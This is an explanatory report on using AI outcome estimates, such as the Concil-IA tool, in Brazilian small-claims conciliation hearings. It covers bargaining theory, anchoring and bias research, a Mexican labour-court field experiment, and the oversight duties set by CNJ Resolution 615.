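# AI outcome estimates in small-claims conciliation: risks, human oversight and the conciliator's role

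## Small claims courts, conciliators and automated outcome estimates

A small claims court uses a simple procedure for claims of low value. Brazil's version, the Juizado Especial Cível (JEC), hears ordinary people's disputes over purchases, services and accidents. Before a JEC judge takes evidence, the two sides meet at a hearing to try to settle. A neutral conciliator often runs this hearing and may suggest terms but cannot impose them.

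Researchers have begun to introduce outcome estimates into conciliation meetings. An outcome estimate is a figure or range, computed from past cases, for what a judge would award if the talks failed. It is meant to give the parties a shared view of the likely judgment, so that they can agree on a sum more easily. Concil-IA, for example, estimates outcomes for passengers' claims against airlines. A research group at the Federal University of Santa Catarina (UFSC), in southern Brazil, built it with the university's own small claims court.

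### One claim, from filing to judgment

A passenger whose flight arrives ten hours late, and whose airline provides neither a meal nor a hotel room, might seek moral damages, which in Brazilian law means compensation for non-financial harm such as distress.

The court charges her no fees at first instance, and costs normally arise only on appeal. She can hand in a written claim or tell a clerk at the court's counter what happened, and the clerk writes it down. Dornelles and Gomes, in *Audiência de conciliação no Juizado Especial Cível*, set out the two money limits in Law 9.099 of 1995, the statute that governs these courts. A claim may not exceed 40 times the monthly minimum wage, and the claimant must have a lawyer if it exceeds 20 times. At the 2025 minimum wage of R$1,518, the limits are about R$61,000 and R$30,000.

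A passenger who claims less than the lower sum may therefore face an airline's lawyer without one of her own. She may be able to do so with a larger claim too. FONAJE, the national forum of small claims judges, holds in its Enunciado 36 (a guideline on how to read the statute) that the duty to have a lawyer applies only from the evidence stage, not to filing the claim or to the conciliation hearing. In *Eficiência, diálogo e modernização*, Rabaneda (2026) reports on his first year on the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the administration of Brazil's courts. He gave an opinion in favour of stating expressly that parties need lawyers in the courts' conciliation centres wherever the law already requires them.

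The next step is the conciliation hearing, which has been allowed by video since 2020. A judge, a conciliator or a lay judge (a lawyer who assists the judge) may preside. Whoever presides must explain the advantages of settling and the risks of continuing the case. Suppose the airline offers R$2,000 and the passenger wants R$8,000. The conciliator may propose a sum in between or a different kind of deal, such as travel credit. If the two sides agree, the conciliator puts the terms in writing and the judge approves them. This approval (*homologação*) makes the settlement enforceable, so the passenger can go back to the same court if the airline does not pay.

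If they fail to agree, the case moves to a hearing, where the judge takes evidence and then decides. The airline can wait until that hearing to present its defence, and can do so orally. Judges at the UFSC court have generally treated a delay of less than four hours as a mere inconvenience and refused moral damages for it. For longer delays, the number of hours and the airline's failure to help both tend to raise the award. The imagined passenger thus has a respectable claim, but the procedure so far has given her no idea what it is worth, while the airline has probably been through it hundreds of times.

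### Conciliator, mediator, arbitrator and judge

Dornelles and Gomes point out that the CNJ's Resolution 125 of 2010, which founded Brazil's national policy on settlement, treated conciliation and mediation as the same instrument. The 2015 Code of Civil Procedure distinguished the two. A conciliator works mainly on disputes between people with no earlier relationship. A consumer's dispute with an airline is a typical example. The conciliator may suggest solutions but may not pressure or intimidate anyone into agreeing. The meeting is normally a single session of offers and counter-offers, aimed at ending the dispute.

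A mediator mainly helps people who have some tie to each other, such as relatives or neighbours. The mediator gets them talking and lets them work out their own terms, whereas a conciliator would propose terms.

Arbitrators and judges, by contrast, decide the dispute. An arbitrator can bind the parties because they agreed to accept the ruling. A judge can bind them without such an agreement, so once the passenger has filed her claim, the airline must answer it or risk losing by default.

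An outcome estimate fits the conciliator's role more easily than the mediator's, since a conciliator is allowed to discuss sums. It also introduces the judge's likely decision into a meeting where nobody has the power to decide the case. The conciliator's duties determine how far they can use the estimate before a suggestion becomes pressure.

### How many cases there are, and how many settle

The CNJ publishes court statistics every year in *Justiça em Números*, most recently in June 2026. Estado de Minas' *Judiciário tem 75,5 milhões de processos pendentes* (2026), which also promotes a company trading in court credits, reports that Brazilians filed a record 40.9 million new cases in 2025 and that 75.5 million cases were pending at the end of the year. Pending cases had been open for an average of three years and seven months. The previous edition, CNJ's *Sumário Executivo Justiça em Números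 2025* (2025), reported 2,103 new cases per judge, compared with 249 in Europe.

Those totals cover every kind of court. For state small claims courts, Dornelles and Gomes took the 2024 figures from the CNJ's online statistics:

| State small claims courts, 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| New cases | 2,431,915 |
| Cases decided | 2,132,726 |
| Conciliation hearings held | 882,040 |
| Settlements approved by a judge | 324,718 |

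The official conciliation rate for these courts was 16.27%, higher than in the ordinary state courts (10.4%) but less than half the rate in the labour courts (37%). Dornelles and Gomes describe the 16.27% in their summary as relative to the number of cases filed, but 324,718 settlements out of 2,431,915 filings is 13.4%. They also give a hearing rate of 52.39%, while their own counts yield about 36 hearings for every 100 new cases. If most approved settlements came out of a hearing, a little over a third of hearings ended in a settlement.

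In *Avanços iniciais do projeto Concil-IA*, Sabo, Maurmann and colleagues (2025) give a much larger figure of 6,155,368 claims filed in small claims courts in 2023, which they credit to the CNJ's 2024 report. The two counts must differ in what they cover. Dornelles and Gomes, for example, left out the federal small claims courts. A collapse in filings from one year to the next cannot explain the gap, because new cases in Brazilian courts as a whole rose by 6.7% in 2024.

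Settlement rates vary widely by state. In 2024 the rate was 63.80% in Mato Grosso do Sul, 25.15% in Maranhão, the next highest, and 8.37% in Amazonas. These large differences suggest that local practice matters, or that courts record settlements differently. Concentrated campaigns have also had higher settlement rates than the everyday average, though they are a poor guide to ordinary weeks. CNJ's *Conciliar é legal* (2025) reports that on a National Conciliation Day in 2006, courts held 83,000 hearings and reached 47,000 agreements.

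Dornelles and Gomes attribute the low number of settlements largely to big companies that are sued repeatedly and have little interest in bargaining. Hearings that end when the company's representative announces that there is "no proposal" have become a joke on Brazilian social media. Dornelles and Gomes would ask such companies beforehand whether they intend to negotiate, and send the case straight to the evidence stage if they do not. They also want better-trained conciliators. Their explanation is an interpretation, not a measured result, but it matters for anyone planning to introduce outcome estimates. If an airline has decided in advance to offer nothing, a better forecast of the likely award may change little, because disagreement about the award is not what prevents a settlement.

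### Online dispute resolution and the uses of AI in it

Online dispute resolution (ODR) means settling a dispute through an internet platform, whether by negotiation, conciliation, mediation or a decision. The platform can be as simple as a form that two people use to exchange offers. Developers who add AI use it for four different jobs.

In court administration, software sorts, routes and prioritises cases. Sabo and colleagues describe VICTOR, a system at Brazil's Supreme Federal Court that identifies appeals connected to legal questions of general importance, and a tool that the public defender's office in Rio de Janeiro uses to rank incoming court notices. A wrong label can delay a case or send it to the wrong desk, but staff can usually correct the error.

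**Drafting and communication.** LLMediator, a research prototype, uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to help people negotiate online, for instance by rewording an angry message so that the other side will read it.

Outcome estimates come from models trained on earlier judgments. These models predict who would win or how much the winner would get, and people still choose what to do with the prediction. Researchers have built such models for several courts, including one that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights will find that a state violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Concil-IA also produces outcome estimates.

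In automated decision-making, the software's output settles the dispute without anyone having to adopt it first. None of the systems that Sabo and colleagues review works this way.

Parties are not legally obliged to accept an estimate as they would a decision, but this distinction can be less clear in a hearing. A consumer without a lawyer who sees a single number on a courthouse screen may not treat it as one opinion among several. If nearly everyone settled at the estimated figure, the model's estimates would in effect determine the level of compensation, even though both parties signed each settlement and a judge approved it.

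### Concil-IA and the model before it

Concil-IA comes from UFSC's research group on electronic government, digital inclusion and the knowledge society, and its project team includes lawyers and computer scientists. It covers only claims for moral damages caused by failures in air travel. The user, who may be a conciliator, a lawyer or one of the parties, first fills in a short form about boarding, delay or cancellation, weather and baggage. To filter out weak cases, the program warns that compensation is unlikely if the passenger missed the flight through her own fault or bad weather prevented the journey. Otherwise, the user answers more detailed questions about matters such as the length of the delay, lost baggage, overbooking, the airline's assistance, and whether the passenger was especially vulnerable, such as being elderly, pregnant or with small children. The program then estimates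 the compensation in reais and charts how much each answer raised or lowered it.

The group had built an earlier model with the same court. They first identified the facts that influence judges, then predicted whether the consumer would win, and finally predicted the amount of moral damages. Conciliators then used the model in real conciliation hearings. Sabo and colleagues report that consumers, airlines and their lawyers saw its predictions, which were meant to help them reach agreement and avoid a longer case.

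The model gave no reasons for its predictions. According to Sabo and colleagues, parties resist a prediction they cannot follow, especially when the sum is lower than the consumer expected, and the consumer may then prefer to wait for the judge. The researchers see this as a reason to add explanations, which became a central aim of Concil-IA. Better explanations would help consumers tell a sound estimate from an unsound one, but some would still refuse a low figure they understood perfectly. A consumer may know something about her case that the model's questions do not cover, or she may just want a judge to hear it, as is her right.

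An early version of Concil-IA sorted cases into bands of compensation and picked the right band only about half the time. The later version predicts a single sum. In 2025 the team evaluated the web interface with eight people, including the court's presiding judge and clerks, who tried it in a controlled setting and filled in a questionnaire. The team concluded that the platform was ready for real hearings but also listed validation in real hearings as future work. The evidence better supports the second statement, because nobody applied the predictions to a real conciliation. The group's experience with actual parties comes from the older model, which lacked the explanations that Concil-IA was designed to provide.

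### Platforms elsewhere

Consumer platforms can do a lot without predicting outcomes. The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, handles small claims online. A person starts with the Solution Explorer, a guided questionnaire that provides legal information and template letters. The parties can then negotiate, and a case manager can help them. If they do not agree, a tribunal member decides the claim. The Solution Explorer helps people understand their position, but it does not estimate what the tribunal member would award.

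The European Union ran a platform for disputes over online purchases until July 2025. It passed a consumer's complaint to the trader and, if both agreed, to an approved dispute resolution body. It did not predict outcomes either. Consumidor.gov.br, a Brazilian government site, is closer to the case of the passenger with the delayed flight. Consumers use it to write directly to companies that have signed up, including airlines, and the company has ten days to reply. There is no conciliator, and the consumer gets no estimate of what a court would award.

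Concil-IA therefore offers something these established services don't, and courts have few precedents to learn from. Sabo and colleagues find the same gap in Brazil, where researchers have produced accurate models of judicial decisions but courts and others still make little use of them to help people settle before a case begins.

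## How an outcome estimate changes a settlement negotiation

The argument for showing parties an outcome estimate rests on a simple economic model of lawsuits, in which each side compares the offer with what it expects from a judgment. The consumer should accept any offer that is more than the award she expects minus her cost of continuing the case. The company should pay anything up to the award it expects plus its own cost of continuing.

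If the consumer wins, she is awarded A. She puts her chance of winning at p, and the company puts it at q. Carrying on with the case costs her c and the company d. She therefore accepts no less than p×A − c, and the company pays no more than q×A + d. If the company's maximum is at least as high as the consumer's minimum, the sums from her minimum to its maximum form the settlement range. If it is lower, no sum suits both sides and the case goes to the judge.

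### A worked example

Suppose a judge would award the passenger with the delayed flight R$6,000 if she won. She thinks her chance of winning is 90%, and the airline thinks it is 50%. Continuing the case would cost her R$300 in time and travel and the airline R$800 in lawyers' fees.

The passenger will accept no less than 0.9 × 6,000 − 300 = R$5,100. The airline will pay no more than 0.5 × 6,000 + 800 = R$3,800. The passenger's minimum is R$1,300 above the airline's maximum, so they don't settle, even though settling would save them a combined R$1,100 in costs.

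If both see an estimate and come to believe her chance is 70%, her minimum falls to R$3,900 and the airline's maximum rises to R$5,000. Any settlement between those amounts leaves both better off than they would expect to be after a judgment.

The two sides do not have to agree completely, because a settlement range exists whenever (p − q) × A is no larger than c + d. With total costs of R$1,100 and an award of R$6,000, their estimates of her chance can differ by up to about 18 percentage points. They started 40 points apart, so each would have to move a little more than halfway towards 70%.

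In *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, a study of labour claims in Mexico City, Sadka, Seira and Woodruff (2018) point to risk and impatience as reasons to settle, in addition to costs. A claimant has one case and may lose it, while a company or a busy lawyer can spread the risk over many. A claimant short of money also values a payment today more than her opponent does. Both pressures lower the minimum the claimant will accept, which widens the range of possible settlements but also allows a patient company to pay less.

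Even when a range exists, the parties may fail to find it. The economists Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that bargaining can break down even when a deal would benefit both sides, because each side hides its limit. The airline in the example would pay R$5,000 but has an incentive to claim that it cannot go above R$4,000. An estimate of the judgment narrows the disagreement about the award but does not stop this kind of bluffing.

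### What an error does to the range

The tool built at UFSC has a mean absolute error of R$1,672, meaning that its estimates differ from the actual awards by that much on average, whether too high or too low. Suppose the judge would award R$6,000, but the estimate is R$1,672 too low and both sides believe it. They then bargain as if the award would be R$4,328.

| What the parties believe | Passenger's minimum | Airline's maximum | Result |
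|---|---|---|---|
| Chance 90% and 50%, award R$6,000 | R$5,100 | R$3,800 | No range |
| Chance 70%, award R$6,000 | R$3,900 | R$5,000 | Range of R$1,100 |
| Chance 70%, award R$4,328 | about R$2,730 | about R$3,830 | Range wholly below the correct one |
| Chance 70%, award R$7,672 | about R$5,070 | about R$6,170 | Range wholly above the correct one |

An error of average size shifts the range by 0.7 × 1,672, or about R$1,170, which is more than the range's width. If the error makes the estimate too low, the passenger could get the most the airline would pay and still receive less than the minimum she would have accepted with a correct estimate.

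Neither side would necessarily notice an inaccurate estimate. They would agree willingly and the court would record a successful conciliation, so a rise in the settlement rate cannot show that the estimates are accurate. The risk is also uneven in practice, because an airline that has seen hundreds of these judgments has a fair chance of spotting an estimate that is R$1,672 too high, while a passenger making her first claim has little to compare a low estimate with.

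### Self-serving prediction

The two sides in a dispute may both expect to win simply because they know different facts. But people also disagree when they have read the same documents, because they tend to predict the judgment that would suit them. Psychologists and economists call this self-serving bias.

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a series of experiments on how outcome estimates affect settlement. Pairs of students read the same file from a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist claimed $100,000 from a driver. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before negotiating, each privately guessed what a real judge had awarded, with a cash bonus for a close guess. Delay cost them money, and if they failed to agree, the judge's award applied.

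When the students knew their roles before reading the file, the two sides' guesses differed by about $18,600 on average, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. Among students who learned their roles only after reading, the guesses differed by about $6,900, and 6% of pairs failed to settle. The file and the incentives were the same, so the bias came from reading the evidence already knowing their side.

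The researchers then looked for a remedy. Telling students about the bias did not help, but when students were asked to list the weaknesses in their own case, 4% of negotiations failed, compared with 35% among students who had not made a list.

The participants were students bargaining over small sums, so their results offer only a plausible mechanism for what might happen in a small claims court. They also suggest which kind of estimate might work. A passenger who sees only a figure can still decide that her case is better than average. Concil-IA's chart of the facts that lowered her estimate is closer to the list of weaknesses, but nobody has yet tested whether it has the same effect.

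### Anchoring

Anchoring happens when a number people have already seen pulls their later offers and judgements towards it. In the classic demonstration, described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65 and asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among people who had seen the 10 and 45% among those who had seen the 65.

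An initial number can also influence lawyers and judges. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2001), American federal magistrate judges read about a badly injured plaintiff and said how much they would award. Some first had to rule on a motion to dismiss the claim because it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for that court. The motion had no merit, given the injuries, but the judges who ruled on it awarded an average of $882,000, while the others awarded $1,249,000. In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006), German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before proposing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a total of three proposed about five months, and those who rolled nine proposed about eight.

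*Opening Offers and Out-of-Court Settlement* (Korobkin and Guthrie, 1994) tested settlement offers in an imaginary dispute over a defective new car. Every participant received a final offer of $12,000. Participants whose opponent had opened at $2,000 were more willing to accept it than those whose opponent had opened at $10,000, because the low opening made the final offer look generous.

An outcome estimate, unlike a roll of the dice, carries real information, so a sensible claimant should move towards it. Anchoring is any movement beyond what that information justifies. For example, a passenger may stay close to an estimate of R$4,000 even after she remembers that the delay made her miss a medical appointment, which the questionnaire never covered. The conciliator may do the same when suggesting terms. The experiments on judges suggest that a judge who has seen the estimate, and who must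 decide the case if the talks fail, may also award something closer to it than she otherwise would.

In these experiments, however, people usually saw one number and had little other information. Orr and Guthrie (2006), in *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, pooled the results of many negotiation studies and found a substantial link between opening offers and final prices, which was weaker where negotiators had more information or experience. In an airline claim, that would make the passenger more easily swayed by an estimate than the airline's lawyer.

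### The experiment in Mexico City's labour court

Sadka and colleagues tested statistical predictions with parties to real cases at the Mexico City Labour Court, which was receiving more than 35,000 cases a year and finishing fewer than 30,000. In nearly all of them, a dismissed worker was claiming severance pay, which by law is at least 90 days' wages. On average, workers collected about half of the legal minimum and a fifth of what they had claimed. More than half of those who won a judgment collected nothing, often because the employer had moved its assets or gone bankrupt.

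About 55% of cases settled, compared with roughly 80% of dismissal cases in Australia and the United States. The researchers suspected that inflated expectations were one reason. In the first phase of the study, workers put their chance of winning at 79%, while employers' lawyers put theirs at 68%. These add up to 147%, so in the model's terms the sides were 47 percentage points apart. The researchers predicted a 41% chance for the workers. In the second phase, workers again put their chance at about 80%, against a prediction of 33%, but employers' lawyers put theirs at only 40%. The lawyers were, if anything, too pessimistic in that phase, and only the workers were overconfident.

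The workers also knew little about their claims. Only 27% knew that the basic entitlement was 90 days' wages, and many could not say what they were suing for.

#### What the parties received

The research team built a "calculator" from closed cases, about 2,200 in the first phase and 5,005 later. Its models used facts from the initial filing, such as the worker's wage, length of service, weekly hours and type of lawyer. Each prediction fitted on one sheet of paper. A trained assistant spent about five minutes explaining it and warned that the figures were averages and might not match this particular case.

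In the first phase, both sides received the same sheet, which showed the legal minimum, the probability of each possible outcome, and the average payment for each. The court's conciliators suggested a simpler version for the second phase. Both sides saw the expected settlement, but workers also saw how often people in similar cases collected nothing, while employers saw how much winning workers collected on average.

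The researchers randomly assigned cases to the calculator or to the ordinary procedure. The first phase covered 636 cases in one division of the court, at any stage of the process. The second covered 1,096 cases in five divisions, all at their first hearing, and randomized whole days instead of single cases. In the third phase, the team approached 1,929 dismissed workers who had come to the court for information and had not yet hired a lawyer.

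#### Settlement on the day

| Cases | Settled that day without the calculator | Added by the calculator |
|---|---|---|
| First phase, all cases | 6% | 5 points |
| First phase, worker present | 19% | 15.5 points |
| Second phase, all cases | 16.5% | 4 points |
| Second phase, worker present | 27% | 14 points |

*Information and bargaining through agents* (Sadka et al, 2024), the peer-reviewed version of the study, describes the effect as nearly doubling the settlement rate. That fits the first phase, in which the rate rose from 6% to 11%. The second phase had a similar gain in percentage points, but from a higher base, so the rate rose by only about a quarter. The second-phase gain also fell just short of the loosest commonly used threshold for statistical significance, so the first phase and the combined data provide firmer evidence.

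In a separate trial, the team checked whether the attention alone had persuaded people to settle. They handed out a leaflet that described the court's conciliators and the option of ending the dispute that day, but contained no prediction. The leaflet had no effect on settlement.

#### The worker's presence

Workers attended only 18% of the hearings, while their lawyers almost always came. When the worker was absent and only the lawyers saw the sheet, the calculator had almost no effect. In CSAE's *Bargaining through Agents Podcast Transcript* (2025), an interview by an Oxford research centre, Enrique Seira calls this one of his favourite results and says he had not expected it.

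Workers might have come to court mainly when a deal was already likely. The study used hearing times to correct for this, because the court assigned them at random and workers came more often to the earliest and latest ones. The correction hardly changed the result.

The researchers think the lawyers did not pass the prediction on. A private lawyer typically charged about US$100 to file and then took 30% of whatever the worker recovered. The typical lawyer had more than 30 cases running and could take risks on each that an unemployed client could not. A client with a realistic view of her chances might settle when her lawyer would prefer to continue. The effect appeared only among workers with private lawyers, which supports this explanation, but only 132 cases involved public lawyers, too few to rule out an effect there. Workers may also have been unwilling to let a lawyer settle on their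 behalf.

#### Later outcomes

A prediction might only bring forward settlements that would have happened anyway. To check, the team went back to the court's records about 42 months after the hearings, when nearly 90% of the cases had ended. Many more cases had settled in both groups, but the gap between them remained, so the calculator had produced settlements that would not otherwise have occurred. Where the worker had been present, the additional effect was 11 percentage points, compared with 13 on the day of the hearing, a difference small enough to be chance.

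| Situation after about 42 months | Ordinary procedure | Calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | 41.3% | 47.8% |
| Judgment with payment | 6.2% | 5.8% |
| Judgment without payment | 26.9% | 19.6% |
| Expired or dropped | 13.6% | 13.7% |
| Still open | 11.9% | 13.1% |

The extra settlements mainly replaced judgments that would have brought the worker nothing. The effect on the amounts workers received is less clear. Sadka and colleagues found no significant difference in average amounts after discounting for delay. When they used a statistical scale that gives more weight to small amounts and less to very large ones, they did find a gain for workers who had been present. Among these workers, the calculator group had fewer very low recoveries and fewer very high ones. The typical worker probably gained, but some workers with strong cases may have settled for less than a judge would have awarded.

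In the third phase, some workers received the calculator before any lawyer was involved. Within two months, 39% of workers without the calculator had settled, and the calculator raised that share by about 6 percentage points. Workers who received it were also about 7 percentage points less likely to report that they had stopped paying for a basic service or lacked money for food. They did not report being significantly happier.

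#### Beliefs and anchoring

The predictions changed people's expectations only modestly. Workers in the third phase initially put their chance of winning at 89% and lowered it by an average of 6 points after seeing the sheet. Only 30% of them lowered it at all. In the worked example, if only the passenger lowered her estimate by 6 points, her minimum would fall from R$5,100 to R$4,740, still far above the airline's R$3,800. Such small changes can therefore matter only when the parties are already close to a deal, which may be why most cases in the experiment did not settle on the day.

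The researchers also checked whether people had simply adopted the printed figure. In the calculator group, 29% of settlements were within 25% of the predicted amount, compared with 24% in the group that never saw a prediction. If anchoring had dominated the bargaining, the difference should have been much larger. This is better evidence about real negotiations than the laboratory studies, but the parties received a sheet with several figures and a warning, and an assistant explained it to them. A single number on a screen might influence them more.

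### What carries over to consumer claims

The attendance result suggests that an estimate may have more effect in small claims courts. Brazil's Law 9.099 requires claimants to come to the hearing in person, so the passenger would see the estimate herself, perhaps without a lawyer as intermediary. But if the calculator worked in Mexico mainly by exposing a conflict between workers and their lawyers, it might have less effect where that conflict is rare. The absence of an effect among clients of public lawyers is weak evidence for this.

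Other differences suggest a smaller effect. Many Mexican workers faced years of waiting and a strong chance of never collecting, so the calculator's estimate was very bad news for them. An airline is far more likely to pay what a judge orders. Severance pay also follows a formula based largely on wages and length of service, while a judge has much more freedom in setting moral damages. Many employers in the Mexican court were small, and both sides could learn from the sheet. An airline already knows the usual awards. If it correctly put the passenger's chance at 70%, only her side would have an estimate to correct. In the example, that could be enough for a settlement, since her minimum of R$5,100 is only R$100 above the R$5,000 that a well-informed airline would pay.

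The model can also explain the "no proposal" hearings that Dornelles and Gomes describe. A company that expects each payment to attract further claims will count the cost of those claims as part of the cost of settling. If the airline in the example put that cost at R$1,500, the most it would pay would fall from R$5,000 to R$3,500. That is below the passenger's minimum of R$3,900, so the two sides could not settle even if they agreed about the likely judgment.

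Brazilian evidence on these questions is thin. Sabo's 2022 doctoral thesis on the older UFSC model, *A machine learning-based model for judgement results prediction and support*, proposed that predictions would empower litigants and make agreement more likely. Sabo had watched hearings at the UFSC court and noticed that conciliators did not suggest terms, because they had no organised information about how the judge would decide. The parties and lawyers who saw the model's predictions received them well, and the predictions came close to the actual results. These findings support the idea that parties find an estimate useful, but they do not establish that more of them settled because of it.

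A different project, at the conciliation centre in Muriaé, Minas Gerais, measured settlement rates but used no outcome estimates. Faria (2024), in *Economia comportamental aplicada à resolução consensual de conflitos*, studied its use of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented that leave people free to decide either way. Before the session, parties filled in a form about what they wanted, what they would not give up and what they thought the other side wanted. The last question was whether they intended to seek an agreement that day. A waiting-room video contrasted the average wait for a judge's decision, two years and eight months, with the chance of resolving the matter the same day.

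The average settlement rate was about 55% in the months before the form was introduced and 63.9% afterwards. But the rate had already been climbing, from 48.3% in May to 61.9% in early August, and it was 61.2% in November, the last month of the study. The study had no control group. The 38 completed forms came mainly from people in family disputes, and only eight people filled in the evaluation, all of whom gave conciliation the top score. Faria acknowledges these limits and draws no firm conclusion from the settlement figures.

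The Muriaé video and the Mexican leaflet both told parties almost the same thing, that they could resolve their dispute today. In Mexico, where the researchers had a control group, that message made no difference. The two projects are only loosely comparable, since the Muriaé project combined several measures and dealt with other kinds of dispute, but the comparison gives a court little reason to expect general encouragement to have the same effect as case-specific information. Faria also recommends telling parties that the court is using nudges, and the same reasoning would apply to a figure that may act as an anchor.

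### Who gains from a shared estimate

Marc Galanter (1974), in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, distinguished "repeat players", who go to court often, from "one-shotters", who go rarely. A repeat player knows the usual awards, has documents and specialist lawyers ready, and can choose which cases to fight. It also spreads its costs over hundreds of claims, so each one costs it little. An airline has all these advantages over a passenger. A passenger without a lawyer is even worse off. Schmitz and Zeleznikow (2021), in *Intelligent Legal Tech to Empower Self-Represented Litigants*, note that people who represent themselves generally obtain lower settlements and judgments.

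An estimate could reduce that disadvantage, most clearly for a claimant who expects too little. Suppose the passenger puts her chance at 40%, while the airline knows it is 70%. Her minimum is R$2,100, and the airline would pay up to R$5,000. It offers R$2,500 and she accepts. If she saw an estimate of 70%, she would refuse anything below R$3,900. The case settles either way, so the settlement rate would not reflect the R$1,400 or more that she gains. The Mexican study offers little guidance here, because its workers' errors were almost all overestimates.

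Schmitz and Zeleznikow also warn that legal technology may merely give more power to companies that can afford data analytics. This is one reason for a public estimate. An airline can study its own past cases whether or not the court provides a tool, so withholding the court's estimate from passengers would not stop the airline from making its own.

When both sides see the estimate, the airline learns roughly what the passenger now believes her claim is worth. If the figure implies that the least she would accept is R$3,900, the airline can offer R$3,950 and stop there. Without the estimate, it could not be sure what she would accept and might have offered more to avoid a hearing. The estimate protects her from a much lower offer but also makes a higher one less likely.

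Even if the estimate is right on average, an airline that knows when it is wrong can also pick the cases in which the error is in its favour. Suppose three passengers each have a 70% chance of winning and an estimated award of R$6,000. From its own records, the airline expects the judge to award R$4,328, R$6,000 and R$7,672. All three passengers trust the estimate and will accept R$3,900. The airline would pay at most R$3,830 to settle the first claim, so it lets that case go to the judge and settles the other two. Those two claims have an average expected award of about R$4,790, compared with R$4,200 based on the estimate.

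Nobody has measured how often airlines would behave this way. The Mexican results are compatible with both accounts. Fewer workers left with nothing and fewer received very large sums, while the simple average did not detectably change. The extra settlements also came disproportionately from cases with modest predicted amounts. The passengers most likely to lose out are those whose strongest facts do not appear in the questionnaire. An offer near the estimate would benefit the airline most in these cases, and these passengers would gain the most by refusing it.

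## Finding out which rules apply to the tool

Before a court tries an outcome estimate on real parties, it has to find out whether the law classes the tool as high-risk, because most of the duties depend on that. The classification depends on who uses the tool, whether it applies the law to the facts of a particular case, and whether the outcome of the procedure is binding. Brazilian courts can largely decide this from who uses the tool and for what task. The question is harder in the European Union, because a settlement is voluntary until the parties sign it and may then be as enforceable as a judgment.

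### Brazil's Resolution 615

Brazilian courts must follow the Conselho Nacional de Justiça's *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025), which replaced a 2020 resolution and added rules on generative AI. It took effect 120 days after publication in March 2025, and courts had twelve months from publication to adapt projects they had already started. Both periods are over, so a court that adopts a tool today must comply from the start.

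#### Tools built by a university

The resolution applies to AI in the judiciary, whoever made it. It defines a developer as any person or body, public or private, that builds or commissions a system, and Article 22 extends the data rules to every model a court adopts. Article 43 allows courts to develop models with outside institutions, provided they respect the resolution and sign an agreement on data protection and confidentiality. A court therefore can't avoid the rules by using a university's tool. Most of the duties, including classifying the tool's risk, fall on the court.

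A research group that trains a model on published judgments, without any court taking part, has no such duties. Once a court joins the project, as in Concil-IA, the court must tell the CNJ when the research ends, when development starts and when the tool goes into use. If the university put an estimator on its own website and a passenger used it at home before filing her claim, the resolution would probably not apply, because no court would be providing the service.

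#### The risk category

Article 10 bans some tools. Courts may not use a system whose results nobody can review or change, or one that recognises emotions from biometric data. They also may not rank people by their behaviour, social situation or personality to judge how plausible their claims are. Concil-IA's questions about age, pregnancy and small children concern how badly a delay affected the passenger, so they probably fall outside this ban. A model that lowered the estimate because the passenger had sued airlines before would come much closer to being banned.

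For everything else, an annex lists high-risk and low-risk purposes. High-risk entry AR4 covers conclusive judgments on how the law or precedents apply to a specific set of facts, and it expressly includes quantifying the damage someone has suffered. An estimate of moral damages fits that description well. The annex covers tools that support a user in these activities as well as tools that perform them, which weakens the objection a developer could raise that a forecast isn't "conclusive" because nobody has to accept it.

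Three of the low-risk entries might seem to fit instead:

| Low-risk entry | Why it might fit | Why it probably doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| BR2: detecting patterns in decisions | The model learns from patterns in past awards | The entry is for internal use by the court |
| BR3: statistical analysis of case law | An estimate is a statistical analysis | The entry is for judges, not for the parties |
| BR5: preparing a high-risk task | The estimate comes before the settlement | The estimate itself quantifies the damage |

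A court should therefore plan for a high-risk classification. If it disagrees, it can give its reasons to the National Committee on AI in the Judiciary, which the resolution created. The committee can reclassify a tool. Its judges and CNJ members vote, while representatives of the bar, the prosecutors, the public defenders and civil society may speak but not vote.

#### What the court has to do

The court must register a high-risk tool in Sinapses, the CNJ's platform for judicial AI, after the preliminary studies but before development begins. But Article 9 recommends classifying a tool during testing, which comes later. A court that waits until then may discover that it should have registered the tool months earlier. The resolution has no separate rule for a tool that a university finished before any court took an interest in it. The nearest equivalent would be to register such a tool before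 adapting it or testing it in the court.

The court must also carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, which is a continuing study of how the tool affects fundamental rights, and publish the conclusions. Where possible, the public should take part, and representatives of the bar, the prosecutors and the public defenders should follow the work. For passengers without a lawyer, the public defender may be the only one of these who speaks for people in their position.

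Before the tool goes live, the court needs plain-language documentation and measures against bias. As far as technically possible, it also needs representative training data, automatic logs and a suitable explanation of the results. Concil-IA's chart of what raised and lowered the estimate would help explain the results. This would have been harder with the older UFSC model, which gave no reasons.

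Articles 32 and 34, on human supervision, require that court staff be able to examine the data and method behind a result, correct the result and depart from it, and that the responsible judge be able to change anything the tool produces. The resolution defines an internal user as anyone who works with the judiciary and uses the tool, which would normally include a conciliator.

Parties are external users, and Article 33 gives them a right to be told, clearly and in simple language, that the court is using AI. The court must stress that the result is advisory and explain that a competent authority will always examine it and make the final decision. This last requirement suits a judgment better than a conciliation, where the parties decide for themselves and the judge only approves the terms. A notice promising a final decision by a judge could mislead the passenger into assuming that somebody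 will correct a bad settlement later. It would be more accurate to tell her that accepting the offer normally ends the case.

High-risk tools need regular audits and continuous monitoring. The court must publish who is responsible for the tool, what it cost, how well it performs and how it might go wrong. The court has 72 hours to report an incident that harms the system's operation, data security or the service. If a discriminatory bias cannot be removed, the court must discontinue the tool. The national committee can set deadlines for correcting other failures and may report those failures to the competent body, but its monitoring is not disciplinary.

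The CNJ also forbids using private or external generative AI for high-risk purposes. A conciliator therefore may not paste a passenger's claim into a commercial chatbot and ask what it is worth. The ban doesn't cover Concil-IA, which calculates a sum from the answers to a form. But a court that wanted a language model to interview the passenger and estimate her award would have to run the model within the judiciary.

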